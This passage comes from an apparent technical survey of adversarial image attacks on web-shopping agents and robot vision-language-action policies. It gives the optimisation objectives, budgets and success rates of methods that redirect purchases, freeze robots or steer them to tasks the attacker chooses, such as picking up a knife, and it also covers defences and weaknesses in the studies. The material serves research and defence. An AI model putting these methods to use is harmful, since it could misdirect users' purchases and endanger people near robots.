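Han and colleagues also had to change the method because SeeAct and WebVoyager have no separate captioner to attack. Instead, they optimised the picture to make the model's written reasoning favour the attacker's item. They used a single screenshot without varying the page, and success on unseen pages fell to between 0% and 5.5%. The low scores are good evidence that changing a model's description or reasoning doesn't reliably change its click, but they don't contradict the original 67%.

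Chameleon lost its main advantage in the retest. Its original command was a web address that stayed the same on every page. Han and colleagues replaced it with a click on a fixed label and halved the perturbation budget to 16/255. Seip and Hein cut the budget further, to 8/255, and replaced the simulated websites with simpler random variations of their own shop page.

Han and colleagues blame Chameleon's low score partly on its long target, which includes text that the parser discards. The long target can't be the only cause, because WebMirage reached 70.4% when it too scored the whole answer. The rebuilt labels probably account for much of the remaining difference, but no experiment removed only those labels from WebMirage.

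### Which tasks and models the results cover

Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent completed without an attack and in which it chose an item other than the attacker's. Every successful attack therefore changed the agent's choice, whereas in the PRAC test about a fifth of the choices would have gone to the attacker's product anyway. The filter raises the success rate by removing tasks that confuse the agent, but lowers it by removing items that the agent already preferred, which Seip and Hein found easier to promote.

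The filter also means that 91.9% is not the share of all shopping requests an attacker could redirect. The models in the WebMirage tests date from about 2024 or earlier, when even the best agents failed most VisualWebArena tasks. LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, for example, are from 2023. PRAC's targets are newer but much smaller than the leading commercial models, with at most about 20 billion parameters in the main tests.

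All three attacks need the parameters of the agent's model or of a closely related one. PRAC pictures made for Qwen3-VL or GLM-4.6V worked almost as well on three fine-tuned versions, but on a fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, success fell to between 35.0% and 57.8%. A picture optimised on three open models at once had almost no effect on two small commercial models. GPT-5.4-nano chose the product slightly less often than before, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite slightly more. Chameleon never transferred between LLaVA-1.5 and the other three models, and WebMirage transferred unreliably across model families.

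WebMirage also succeeded more often with larger perturbations and larger pictures. On shopping tasks, its success rate was 93.8% at a perturbation size of 16/255 and 73.2% at 8/255. Success averaged 97.4% when the picture filled 10% of the screenshot and 62.8% when it filled 2%. Picture size may partly explain the lower rates on the home-services site, where listings often have small pictures.

A website may also compress the pictures that sellers upload. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* that JPEG compression cut PRAC's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and that including the compression in the optimisation raised it only to 53.3%.

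WebMirage targets labels, so it does not cover agents that output screen coordinates. Ran and Zhao's attack redirects coordinates, but it optimises every pixel of a known screenshot for one fixed destination. PRAC needs neither a label nor fixed coordinates, so it is the better fit for coordinate-based agents on a page that changes.

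## Altering a robot's camera frames to change its actions

One wrong command usually moves a robot arm only slightly, and the next camera frame shows the policy where the arm has ended up. An attacker therefore has to mislead the policy repeatedly as the view changes, whereas one wrong click can be enough for a web agent to buy an attacker's product. The most direct way to mislead the policy is to alter each frame digitally, after the camera has captured it and before it reaches the model.

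### What the attacker needs on a real robot

A camera sends its frames over a cable or a network to the computer that runs the policy. To alter the frames, an attacker would have to run code on that computer, tamper with the camera's software, or intercept an unprotected video stream, for instance when the policy runs on a remote server.

An attacker who can alter a robot's camera frames can make it fail without computing any gradients, by replacing the frames with a black image or an old recording. An attacker who controls the robot's computer might also be able to send motor commands directly. A faint perturbation is more useful when a person or program checks the video for tampering, or when the attacker wants the robot to carry out a different task.

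For the main attacks, researchers edited frames in a simulator or a recorded dataset rather than breaking into a robot. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, treat full-frame perturbations as a worst-case test of how much a policy depends on fine visual detail, and do not claim that the same changes would work physically. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also mentions research in which spoofing a robot's visual sensors caused severe failures.

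### From a wrong token to a wrong movement

OpenVLA outputs one token for each of an action's seven numbers, and each token stands for one of 256 bins. On a range from −1 to 1, a bin is 2/256 wide, or about 0.0078. If an altered frame makes the model choose a token ten bins too high, the command changes by about 0.08. If a command of 1 moves the gripper 5 cm, the error is about 4 mm.

A single wrong token can also cause a much larger error, because each token encodes an entire number. It can turn a full-speed movement to the left into one to the right, or open the gripper while the robot is holding a bowl.

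To choose the robot's movement, an attacker can raise the probability of particular action tokens, much as the malicious image patches did for the tokens of a program. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this objective for robot policies in general. An OpenVLA action is only seven tokens long. If each token has a probability of 97%, all seven appear 81% of the time, compared with 37% for all the tokens of a 33-token program.

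A robot attacker can also tolerate near misses, since a neighbouring bin produces almost the same movement. But the objective depends only on the probability of the exact target token, so an error of one bin counts the same as an error of 200.

### How errors add up, and how new frames correct them

If every command is off by 4 mm in the same direction and nothing corrects the error, the gripper will be 10 cm from where it should be after 25 commands, or about four seconds of OpenVLA's operation. If each error is instead equally likely to point forwards or backwards, most cancel out and the typical offset is about 2 cm.

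A policy can use each new frame to correct its earlier errors. Suppose it removes a fifth of the gripper's offset from the intended path at each step, and the attack then adds 4 mm in the same direction. The offset levels off at 4/0.2 = 20 mm. That error may not matter while the arm crosses the table, but it could make the gripper miss the rim of a bowl.

Trinh and colleagues measured how much error three policies could tolerate with clean images. They added random noise to every number in the robot's commands except the gripper's. With a standard deviation of 0.1, all three policies still completed at least 76% of their tasks. At 0.5, none completed more than 9%. If their commands use the −1 to 1 scale, 0.1 is about 13 bins, so a policy can often complete its task despite random errors of about ten bins.

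An attack on the camera frames is harder to recover from because it can keep causing errors in the same direction and corrupts the frames that the policy would use to detect them. The arm may also end up in a position unlike any in the training data, from which the policy never learned to recover.

### Pushing the encoder's output away from the truth

The simplest objective ignores actions altogether. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, assume that the attacker has the parameters of OpenVLA's encoders and projector but not those of its language model. For each new frame, the attack records the projected vectors F_clean and looks for an altered frame whose vectors F maximise

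1 − cos(F, F_clean)

The unaltered frame's vectors already match F_clean exactly, so the gradient there is zero and the search starts from slight random noise instead. The policy then acts on the altered frame, the arm moves, and the attack repeats on the next frame.

Zhang and colleagues attacked four OpenVLA models, each fine-tuned for one LIBERO suite, in 500 trials per suite.

| Change to each frame | Average failure rate |
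|---|---|
| None | 23.5% |
| Random noise, 4/255 | 25.2% |
| ADVLA, 2/255, two gradient steps | 39.2% |
| ADVLA, 4/255, four gradient steps | 90.7% |
| ADVLA, 4/255, six gradient steps | 100% |

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the failures came from the direction of the changes. The number of steps mattered as well as the budget, so the low figure at 2/255 may be partly due to running too few steps.

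A sparse version of ADVLA alters only the 10% of tiles that receive the most attention from one of the encoders, most of which show the robot arm. It also reached 100%. With four gradient steps, it did about as well as the full-frame version (91.4% against 90.7%), which makes sense if self-attention spreads the disturbance from the altered tiles to the rest.

The attack's speed would be a problem on a real robot. Each gradient step took about 0.06 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, so six steps took about 0.36 seconds per frame. OpenVLA normally sends a command about every 0.17 seconds. A simulator can wait for the attack to finish, but a real robot would slow to roughly two commands a second, and someone might notice.

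ADVLA is untargeted. The robot failed every task, but the attacker had no say in where the arm went.

Some newer policies failed less completely. Trinh and colleagues tested three policies that do not use flow matching against an untargeted full-frame attack with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs numbers directly instead of tokens, fell from 96.5% task success to 18.2%. DeepThinkVLA, which writes out its reasoning before acting, fell from 93.0% to 49.8%. RD-VLA, which reasons by repeating an internal computation, fell from 89.2% to zero.

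When the attack used one gradient step instead of ten, the order of the first two policies reversed, with OpenVLA-OFT keeping 83.5% and DeepThinkVLA 55.8%. Testing with only the weaker attack would have made the wrong policy look more robust.

DeepThinkVLA's robustness probably didn't come from its written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues added random noise to the images and found no clear difference in task success between having the reasoning on and off. They didn't repeat this test with PGD, and they tested only one model for each kind of reasoning.

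### Patches and plain noise in VLA-Fool

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, introduced VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on a robot's instructions, its images or both. The visual part includes optimised patches that they pasted into the frames of a LIBERO-tuned OpenVLA. They looked for the patch that maximises

‖A − M(I_adv, T)‖²

where A is the correct action and M(I_adv, T) is the model's action given the patched image and the instruction T. This rewards any large error, whatever its direction. With the patch on the robot's arm, every task failed. With a patch made to resemble a small object in the scene, 75.4% failed.

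The tests also included noise that can be added without access to the model. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, led to an average failure rate of 84.9%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels led to 48.5%. These changes are far larger than ADVLA's limit of four brightness levels.

The noise may have caused fewer of these failures than the averages suggest, because the results include no failure rate for clean images. With Gaussian noise, OpenVLA failed 21.4% of the Spatial tasks and 19.1% of the Goal tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured failure rates of 15.3% and 20.8% for similar models on clean images, so the noise may have had little effect on those two suites. It clearly had an effect on the Object suite, where OpenVLA failed 86.7% of the tasks with noise, compared with 11.6% for the similar models on clean images.

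Yan and colleagues also ran only five trials per task and stopped each one after 200 steps, which may have cut some long tasks short. They report an average failure rate for speckle noise of 83.3% in their text but 53.8% in their table, and the table's figures for the four suites support 53.8%.

### Making the robot stop responding

FreezeVLA aims to stop the robot from moving at all. Wang and colleagues argue that attacks that cause wrong movements often stop working because the arm or the camera moves and the perturbation no longer fits the view. A robot that stands still keeps nearly the same view. Its operator may also think it has finished its task or is waiting for a new one.

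The target is whatever output makes a particular policy stop. For OpenVLA it is a token that means "do nothing", and for SpatialVLA, another open policy, it is the token that ends the output.

The attacker has the model's parameters but doesn't know what the user will ask for, so FreezeVLA optimises each image against 20 possible instructions. It replaces words in these instructions with synonyms that make the robot less likely to freeze, alters the image until the robot is likely to freeze even with the new wording, and repeats both steps. The replacements don't always preserve the meaning. "Put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and eventually "put the bowl on the see cable car".

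The table shows how often the altered images froze each model at a budget of 4/255.

| Method | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised on one instruction | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Optimised on 20 random instructions | 92.0% | 49.0% | 25.4% |
| Optimised on 20 instructions from a language model | 93.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| FreezeVLA, with instructions from a language model | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |

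Most of the gain came from using many instructions. The synonym search added only 2 to 11 percentage points to the strongest alternative.

Wang and colleagues altered images from LIBERO's recorded data and checked the model's output, without running a real or simulated robot. The 95.4% is therefore a share of images, not of robots that stayed still. To keep a robot frozen, the attacker would have to keep supplying altered frames, since one clean frame could set it moving again. Wang and colleagues' argument about the fixed view suggests that this would be fairly easy, but they didn't test it.

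The 59.8% result for π0 is weak evidence about flow matching. Wang and colleagues say that π0 also stops when it outputs an end token, but the flow-matching version of π0 has no such token. They may have tested a version that outputs its actions as tokens.

### Why flow matching needs a different objective

A flow-matching policy has no action tokens whose probability an attacker could raise, because it turns random noise into a chunk of actions, usually in ten steps. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, write each step as

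A^(τ+Δτ) = A^τ + Δτ · v(A^τ, o)

Here A^τ is the unfinished chunk, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions), and Δτ is the step size. The direction v depends on the unfinished chunk and on o, the policy's inputs, including the camera images.

An attacker could compare finished action chunks, but the gradient would have to pass through all ten steps, and the starting noise changes each time. Disturbing the predicted velocity v directly avoids this, although the gradients from different steps can conflict. Tae and Lee measured how the pixels of a small patch affected v at each step of π0. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so pixel changes that increased the error at one step tended to reduce it at the other. When they added the gradients for all ten steps, more than half of their combined length cancelled out.

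They also used the patched image in just one step and the clean image in the others. An error from an early step first shrank, then grew about threefold by the end.

These findings may explain why flow-matching policies looked safer in earlier tests. Tae and Lee write that π0 was much more robust in a previous benchmark than policies that output tokens, which they attribute to attacks that ignored how π0 generates its actions. Pang and colleagues likewise report that patches made on an ancestor model barely work on policies with flow-matching action heads.

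### Redirecting a robot to another task

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested full-frame perturbations on flow-matching policies. The attacker's goal was to make the robot complete a different task from the one the user requested, which is much harder than making it fail. In one pair of tasks, the user asks the robot to put cream cheese in a bowl and the attacker wants it to turn on the stove.

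The perturbation δ is the same in every frame. For flow-matching policies, the attack minimises the average, over selected values of τ, of

‖ v(A^τ, o + δ, user's instruction) − v(A^τ, o, attacker's instruction) ‖²

with o now standing for the camera image alone. The policy itself supplies the target. The attacker finds out what it would do with a clean image and the attacker's instruction, then looks for pixel changes that produce the same direction under the user's instruction.

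The simplest way to get images for optimising a perturbation is to record a successful run of the attacker's task. But the attacked robot drifts from the recorded path, and the recorded actions then no longer suit its position. In one scene, three perturbations optimised on such recordings matched the recorded actions more closely than the new attack did, yet all three failed when the robot ran.

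The new attack, TRACO, keeps updating its images and targets:

1. It runs the robot in a simulator with the current perturbation and records where the robot goes.
2. It compares the gripper's path with a successful run of the attacker's task and finds the last checkpoint before the two separate.
3. At that checkpoint and the earlier ones, it gets new target actions from the policy, using the attacker's instruction and clean images.
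4. It adjusts the perturbation to match these targets, then runs the robot again.

Including the earlier checkpoints matters because the attack applies the same perturbation to every frame, so a change that helps the robot turn the stove's knob could stop it from reaching the stove.

Ye and colleagues tested five policies on five pairs of LIBERO tasks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task in layouts not used for optimisation.

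| Policy | How it produces actions | Fixed recordings | TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI, modelled on π0 | Flow matching | 45.6% | 79.6% |
| GR00T | Flow matching | 60.0% | 93.6% |
| LangForce | Flow matching | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| OFT | Numbers output directly | 24.0% | 79.6% |
| FAST | Tokens | 8.8% | 45.2% |

With random noise, no robot completed the attacker's task in these layouts, so the redirections weren't accidents.

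Flow matching gave no visible protection in these tests. FAST, which was attacked with the action-token objective, was the hardest policy to redirect. But it also runs on an older and smaller VLM than the other four, so its tokens may not be the reason. All five policies use Qwen VLMs, so the results for PI may not carry over exactly to the released π0, which uses PaliGemma.

Updating the targets accounted for much of the improvement. On PI, the attack succeeded in new layouts 35.2% of the time with fixed images and targets, 54.8% with updated ones chosen at random, and 79.6% when TRACO chose the updated ones by progress. Rewording the user's instruction hardly affected the attack; its average success rate across the five policies was 75.9% before and 76.0% after.

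A fixed perturbation is much easier to use than ADVLA's, because adding the same numbers to every frame takes almost no time. The attacker must do more work to prepare it, and needs the policy's parameters, the user's likely instruction and a simulator that resembles the scene. For PI, preparation for one pair of tasks took about an hour and a half on one data-centre graphics card, including around 50 simulated runs.

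An attacker using TRACO is also limited to tasks the robot can already perform when asked, because TRACO takes its targets from the policy. Ye and colleagues note that the method may also fail when the robot reaches a position from which the policy can't recover, because the policy's actions are then poor targets.

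## Printed patches optimised against a known robot policy

An attacker can use a printed patch without access to the robot's computer or video stream, by leaving it on the table or a wall in view of the robot's camera. The attacker still needs the policy's parameters to compute the pattern, unless a patch optimised against a different policy also works on this one.

An attacker who prints a patch can't control the exact pixel values the model receives. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the lighting and camera change the colours again. A square patch lying on the table appears slanted in the image, and the arm or an object may cover part of it as the robot reaches. Fine detail disappears too, because if an 18 cm print spans 42 pixels of the model's image, each pixel averages about 4 mm of paper.

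Researchers often prepare a patch for this with expectation over transformation, the method used for the 3D-printed turtle. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a robot attack unrelated to the web attack of the same name, also uses measurements of the scene to calculate how a flat sheet on that table appears from that camera, and a small network to predict how printing and photographing the sheet will change its colours.

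A fixed camera helps the attacker because a stationary patch covers the same pixels in every frame while the arm moves around it. Many policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. In that view, the patch rotates, grows as the gripper approaches, and may disappear. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) therefore models perspective and occlusion in both views while optimising a patch, so that its position and whatever hides it are consistent across the two images.

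### Three ways to push the arm off course

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) designed three objectives for patches against OpenVLA. An ordinary classifier attack lowers the probability of the correct answer, which may only shift OpenVLA's output to a neighbouring action bin and barely change the arm's path.

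The action-discrepancy objective rewards large errors. For each number it attacks, it finds the end of the range farthest from the correct value. If the correct command is 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, that end is −1. It then averages the values of all 256 bins, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, and minimises

Σᵢ (average valueᵢ − farthest valueᵢ)²

If the model puts all its probability on 0.3, the loss is 1.69. Shifting all of it to the next bin lowers the loss only to 1.67, while shifting half of it to −0.9 lowers the loss to 0.49. Averaging over the bins makes the loss change smoothly, which helps the optimisation. But the robot executes the most probable bin, so it would still move correctly with 51% on 0.3 and 49% on −0.9.

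The position-aware objective treats the three movement numbers as one direction in space. With y as the correct movement and y_adv as the movement under attack, it minimises

α · cos(y_adv, y) + β / ‖y_adv − y‖

The first term falls as the arm turns away from the correct direction, and the second falls as the two movements grow further apart. The coefficients α and β weight the two terms.

The targeted objective raises the probability of chosen action tokens. In the tests, the target was zero, meaning no movement along the attacked axes.

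Taowen Wang and colleagues made some patches from simulated images and others from recordings of real robots. They tested both kinds on four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned for one LIBERO suite, with 500 trials per suite. The table shows average failure rates when the attack targeted all three movement numbers.

| Patch | Made from simulated images | Made from real recordings |
|---|---|---|
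| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Lowers the probability of the correct token | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| Action-discrepancy | 100% | 100% |
| Position-aware | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Targeted, no movement | 100% | 86.6% |

The paper calls the right-hand setting "physical", but all these tests ran in the simulator. The older classifier objective was enough for patches made from simulated images. The action-discrepancy objective was clearly better only with the real recordings. The position-aware objective did worse than the older one in both columns.

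The action-discrepancy patch made from simulated images caused every task to fail, although it shifted the three commands by an average of only 17.9% of the largest possible error. The failure rate also depended on which axis was attacked. Holding one of the rotation numbers at zero caused only 67.6% of tasks to fail, probably because many of the tasks hardly need that rotation.

Some of the finished patches resembled the joints of a robot arm. Taowen Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA relies too much on the arm's appearance because its training data covered few kinds of robots and camera angles.

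### Patches that look more like ordinary pictures

A patch of colourful noise is easy to notice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced DURA, an attack that makes more natural-looking patches with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures.

DURA starts from an ordinary picture, adds some noise and lets the diffusion model remove it step by step. After each step, it moves the picture slightly towards producing the attacker's chosen action:

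z_next = D(z_mix) − s · g

Here D is one denoising step, g is the gradient of the attack's loss, and s is the step size. The diffusion model works on a compressed form of the picture. Before each step, DURA produces z_mix by blending this compressed picture with the version that would exist at that point without an attack. Both the denoising and the blending pull the picture back towards something ordinary.

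On six software measures of image quality, DURA's patches were closer to the unpatched scene than patches optimised for Taowen Wang and colleagues' three objectives. None of these measures tests whether people notice a patch.

With white-box access, DURA made every task fail on all four LIBERO suites, both for OpenVLA and for π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs tokens. Taowen Wang and colleagues' targeted objective did about as well on OpenVLA but made only 58.0% of tasks fail on π0-FAST. In a separate test on the Spatial suite, a DURA patch covering 2% of the image made 77% of tasks fail, and one covering 5% made 99% fail.

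DURA can also work without the policy's parameters if the attacker can submit images and observe the resulting actions. It tries many variations of the patch and estimates which changes bring the actions closer to the target. Patches made this way caused failure rates of 86.0% on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST, but each took 204,800 queries. At OpenVLA's usual speed of about six actions a second, this would take more than nine hours.

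Image processing offered little protection. Even under the strongest JPEG compression tested, OpenVLA failed 90% of its tasks and π0-FAST failed all of its tasks. A patch can completely change the pixels it covers, so it doesn't depend on the faint differences between pixels that compression removes. Defending against patches may require changing the policy itself, for example by training its vision encoder to resist them.

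Han and colleagues also printed a patch for a Franka robot arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into the camera's view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This goes further than FreezeVLA's test, which never ran a robot. A patch's effects could also last after it is removed, for instance if the robot has already dropped something. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) is about such effects.

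### Failures caused by a harmless patch

DURA's 100% failure rate includes tasks that OpenVLA would have failed anyway. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of all tasks without a patch, and 39.5% when Han and colleagues added a clean patch, an ordinary picture with no attack in it. The optimised pattern therefore accounts for about 60 percentage points of DURA's result, rather than the 76 suggested by a comparison with no patch.

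The comparison with a clean patch matters even more for weaker attacks. When Han and colleagues adapted Taowen Wang and colleagues' targeted attack to work from queries alone, OpenVLA's failure rate was 42.3%. That is almost 19 percentage points higher than with no patch, but less than three points higher than with a clean one. On two of the four suites, the attack caused fewer failures than the clean patch.

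| Suite | No patch | Clean patch | Query-only version of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 27.0% | 43.0% |
| Object | 11.6% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Goal | 20.8% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| Long | 46.3% | 67.0% | 60.0% |

Unoptimised patches had different effects in different studies. Random noise raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about five percentage points in Taowen Wang and colleagues' tests, where the patches didn't cover any objects or the robot. Pang and colleagues' grey square raised it by more than 20 points. A fair control must therefore match the attack patch's size and position in the same experiment.

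Even the 39.5% needs some caution. The no-patch figures for all four suites are identical to those Taowen Wang and colleagues published earlier, so Han and colleagues probably reused them. If they did, part of the 16-point gap could come from differences between the two experiments.

Han and colleagues also measured how often OpenVLA chose the attacker's target action. It did so in 25.0% of steps with no patch and 82.0% with DURA, which is good evidence that the attack steered the robot. But the only baseline in this comparison was no patch, and their account of the Franka demonstration doesn't describe a test with a clean print. Without one, it's unclear how much the pattern contributed to the arm stopping and how much was due to something unfamiliar appearing in front of it.

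### A patch designed from the first few frames

A real attacker may not have recordings of the robot completing its task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who observes only the first 10 to 40 frames, then designs a single patch that stays in place for the rest of the task. The method requires the gripper's positions and the model's attention weights, and updates the patch with gradients, so the attacker still knows a great deal about the policy.

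The attack first finds the part of the last observed frame that the model attends to most when processing the instruction. It puts the patch there and then minimises

−λ₁ Σ d² − λ₂ Σ cos(m, u)

The first sum covers nouns in the instruction, such as "bowl". For each noun, d is the distance the patch moves the centre of the model's attention. In the second sum, m is the movement the model predicts for a frame, and u is whichever of a set of random directions would bend the gripper's path most sharply. The attack is therefore designed to move the model's attention away from the right object and make the arm swerve.

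OpenVLA's average failure rate across the four LIBERO suites was 58.7% when the attacker had 10 frames and 81.0% when the attacker had 30. With the same 30 frames and as many optimisation steps, the action-discrepancy attack reached only about 59%, although it had made every task fail in its original tests.

These rates probably aren't comparable with those from other studies. With 10 frames, the failure rate under the action-discrepancy attack was 12.0% on the Long suite, but in Taowen Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 46.3% of Long tasks even with no patch. The two studies may have counted different sets of trials or used different versions of the policy.

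An attacker would also struggle to do all this during a single task. At six commands a second, 30 frames take five seconds, and computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. But tasks in the Spatial suite last at most 220 steps, or about 37 seconds. The attack is more plausible against a robot that repeats the same job, because the attacker can watch one run and have the patch ready for a later one.

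### Changing what a robot plans to do

Some policies write out a plan before they act, and Huang and colleagues designed TRAP to change that plan. They attacked three such policies. InstructVLA describes the next subtask in words, GraspVLA gives the coordinates of a box around the object it will pick up, and MolmoAct predicts the path of the movement.

Huang and colleagues first tested how much the plan matters by giving each policy an instruction for one task and a plan for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the plan 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. The plan and the instruction had about equal influence on the other two policies.

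TRAP optimises the patch to raise the probability of each token in the attacker's plan. A second term in the objective pulls the robot's actions towards the attacker's target actions. A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the attacker's task, such as picking up a can instead of an orange. The table shows average success rates in simulation.

| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
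|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Targets the actions only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Targets the plan only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
| Targets both | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |

Random noise almost never made a robot complete the attacker's task, so chance can explain few of the attack's successes. For MolmoAct and GraspVLA, most of the attack's effect came from changing the plan. InstructVLA often wrote the subtask the attacker wanted but then repeated the same movements, which explains why the attack on it also needed the action term.

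The patches worked almost as well on new arrangements of the objects, with an average success rate of 51.6% compared with 52.5%. Rewording the user's instruction had little effect on the attack against MolmoAct in a test on one task, but it cut the attack's success rate against InstructVLA from 67.4% to 25.1%.

Defenders can also check a written plan for signs of an attack. Huang and colleagues built simple detectors that compare the plan with the user's instruction. The detectors rejected 87% to 93% of attacked cases, but also 13% to 23% of normal ones.

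An attacker who knows about such a check might design a patch that passes it. Trinh and colleagues tested a related check, which compares DeepThinkVLA's plan with its actions. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance, the check scored 0.996 against a simple attack and 0.493 against one optimised to evade it.

### Altering the surface of an object

An attacker can also change the surface of an object that the robot handles, so that the pattern moves and turns with it. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared such surfaces with a flat patch. The robot's failure rate with the flat patch fell from 100% to 67.4% when they changed the camera angle, and to 63.4% when they rotated the object. With the altered surfaces, the failure rate was about 81% to 88% across changes in camera angle, object rotation and position.

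LIBERO's simulator can't compute gradients for an object's colours, so Chen and colleagues drew the object in a second graphics program that can, and pasted it into the simulator's image of the scene. Pasting in the object with its original surface changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 points. The attack also gives more weight to frames in which the scene changes quickly, such as when the gripper closes on an object, because a mistake there is more likely to ruin the task.

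OpenVLA's average failure rate rose from 24.1% to 88.1%, and π0.5's rose from 2.8% to 69.3%. With random noise on the object's surface, the rates were only 31.1% and 7.4%.

In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) used one surface for all ten tasks in a suite and tried to make the arm move upwards. They altered either a plate or a bowl, and for π0.5 they included the altered object in both the main and wrist camera images. The table averages task success over both objects and two LIBERO suites.

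| Surface | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched simulator image | 82.0% | 98.0% |
| Original surface, redrawn | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Random noise | 65.5% | 96.8% |
| UniTexture | 41.3% | 55.5% |

OpenVLA and π0.5 both lost a little over 40 percentage points under attack. Random noise alone accounted for 16.5 of those points for OpenVLA but almost none for π0.5.

The two policies also failed in different ways. On the Spatial suite, the altered bowl shifted π0.5's vertical commands upwards by an average of 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bowl optimised for OpenVLA cut that policy's success to 25% but shifted its commands slightly downwards, so the attacker disrupted the task without controlling the arm's direction. The direction of the push also affected π0.5's success, which was 33% with an altered plate that pushed the arm upwards and 91% with one that pushed it downwards, probably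 because the arm has to move down to reach objects anyway.

### Trials on real arms

Dai and colleagues worked only in simulation, but several other teams tested printed patterns on real robots.

| Study | What the attacker placed | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues | Print within the camera's view | Disrupted task | Over 43% of 100 trials |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | 18 cm print on a board facing the camera | Failed task | 88% and 92% on two tasks, up from 28% and 42% without the print |
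| Chen and colleagues | 3D-printed objects with altered surfaces | Failed task | 66.8% to 67.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Sheet on a table, with nothing on top | Robot picks up a knife instead of a carrot | 5 of 15 trials |
| Huang and colleagues | Tablecloth with objects on top | Same | 19 of 50 trials |
| Ye and colleagues | Print on a wall | Robot picks up a watch instead of a toy bee | 8 of 15 trials |

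The 88% and 92% are hard to interpret because Xiaofei Wang and colleagues compared the attack only with an empty workspace, and an 18 cm board in front of the robot might cause some failures whatever its pattern. The pattern probably mattered, since the failure rates rose by 60 and 50 percentage points, far more than a grey square caused in simulation. Testing a board with a harmless picture would have shown how much of the increase came from the pattern.

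Picking up a knife instead of a carrot is harder to explain as an ordinary failure. The sheet on the table changed GraspVLA's plan at least once in 13 of the 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only five. With so few trials, the true completion rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 62%. A smoother tablecloth pattern, designed to look more like an ordinary picture, worked in 17 of 50 trials, nearly as often as the original.

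Ye and colleagues used a small SO-101 robot arm, which completed the toy bee task in all 15 trials without a patch. Their patch made the arm pick up the watch in eight trials. A patch optimised only to produce the target actions did so in four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

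## Patches that work on robot policies the attacker never had

A company that fine-tunes a robot policy on its own recordings may keep the resulting parameters private, but an attacker could still use a public policy as a surrogate.

Patches that target one policy's action tokens tend to transfer badly. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the older action-discrepancy objective to make a patch against the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO's Spatial suite. With this patch, the versions for the other three suites failed 92% to 100% of their tasks, but UniVLA, a policy that represents actions differently, failed only 18% on average, compared with 5% without a patch.

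The action-discrepancy attack computes its gradient from OpenVLA's 256 action bins back through the whole model. Its patch can therefore exploit quirks in how OpenVLA turns vectors into bins, which a policy without bins doesn't have. An attack on features, such as ADVLA, instead changes the vectors inside the model, regardless of what movement results. If another policy computes similar vectors, the same patch may corrupt them too, and that policy then chooses its actions from the corrupted vectors.

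Gupta and colleagues' analysis of rotated networks doesn't rule out patches that transfer between robot policies. The rotation protects the second network only when an attacker alters internal vectors directly. A patch changes the pixels instead, and each network computes its own vectors from them.

### Disturbing the encoder's output

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). It uses the parameters of a policy's encoders but not those of the large model behind them. EDPA looks for the patch that maximises

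α · L_patch + (1 − α) · L_align

where

L_patch = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, pᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, pⱼ′)/τ) ]

L_align = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ) |

Here pᵢ is the projected vector of tile i in the clean image, pᵢ′ is the vector of the same tile after the patch is added, and wⱼ is the vector of token j in the instruction. There are N tiles and M tokens, α balances the two terms, and τ controls how sensitive L_patch is to differences in similarity.

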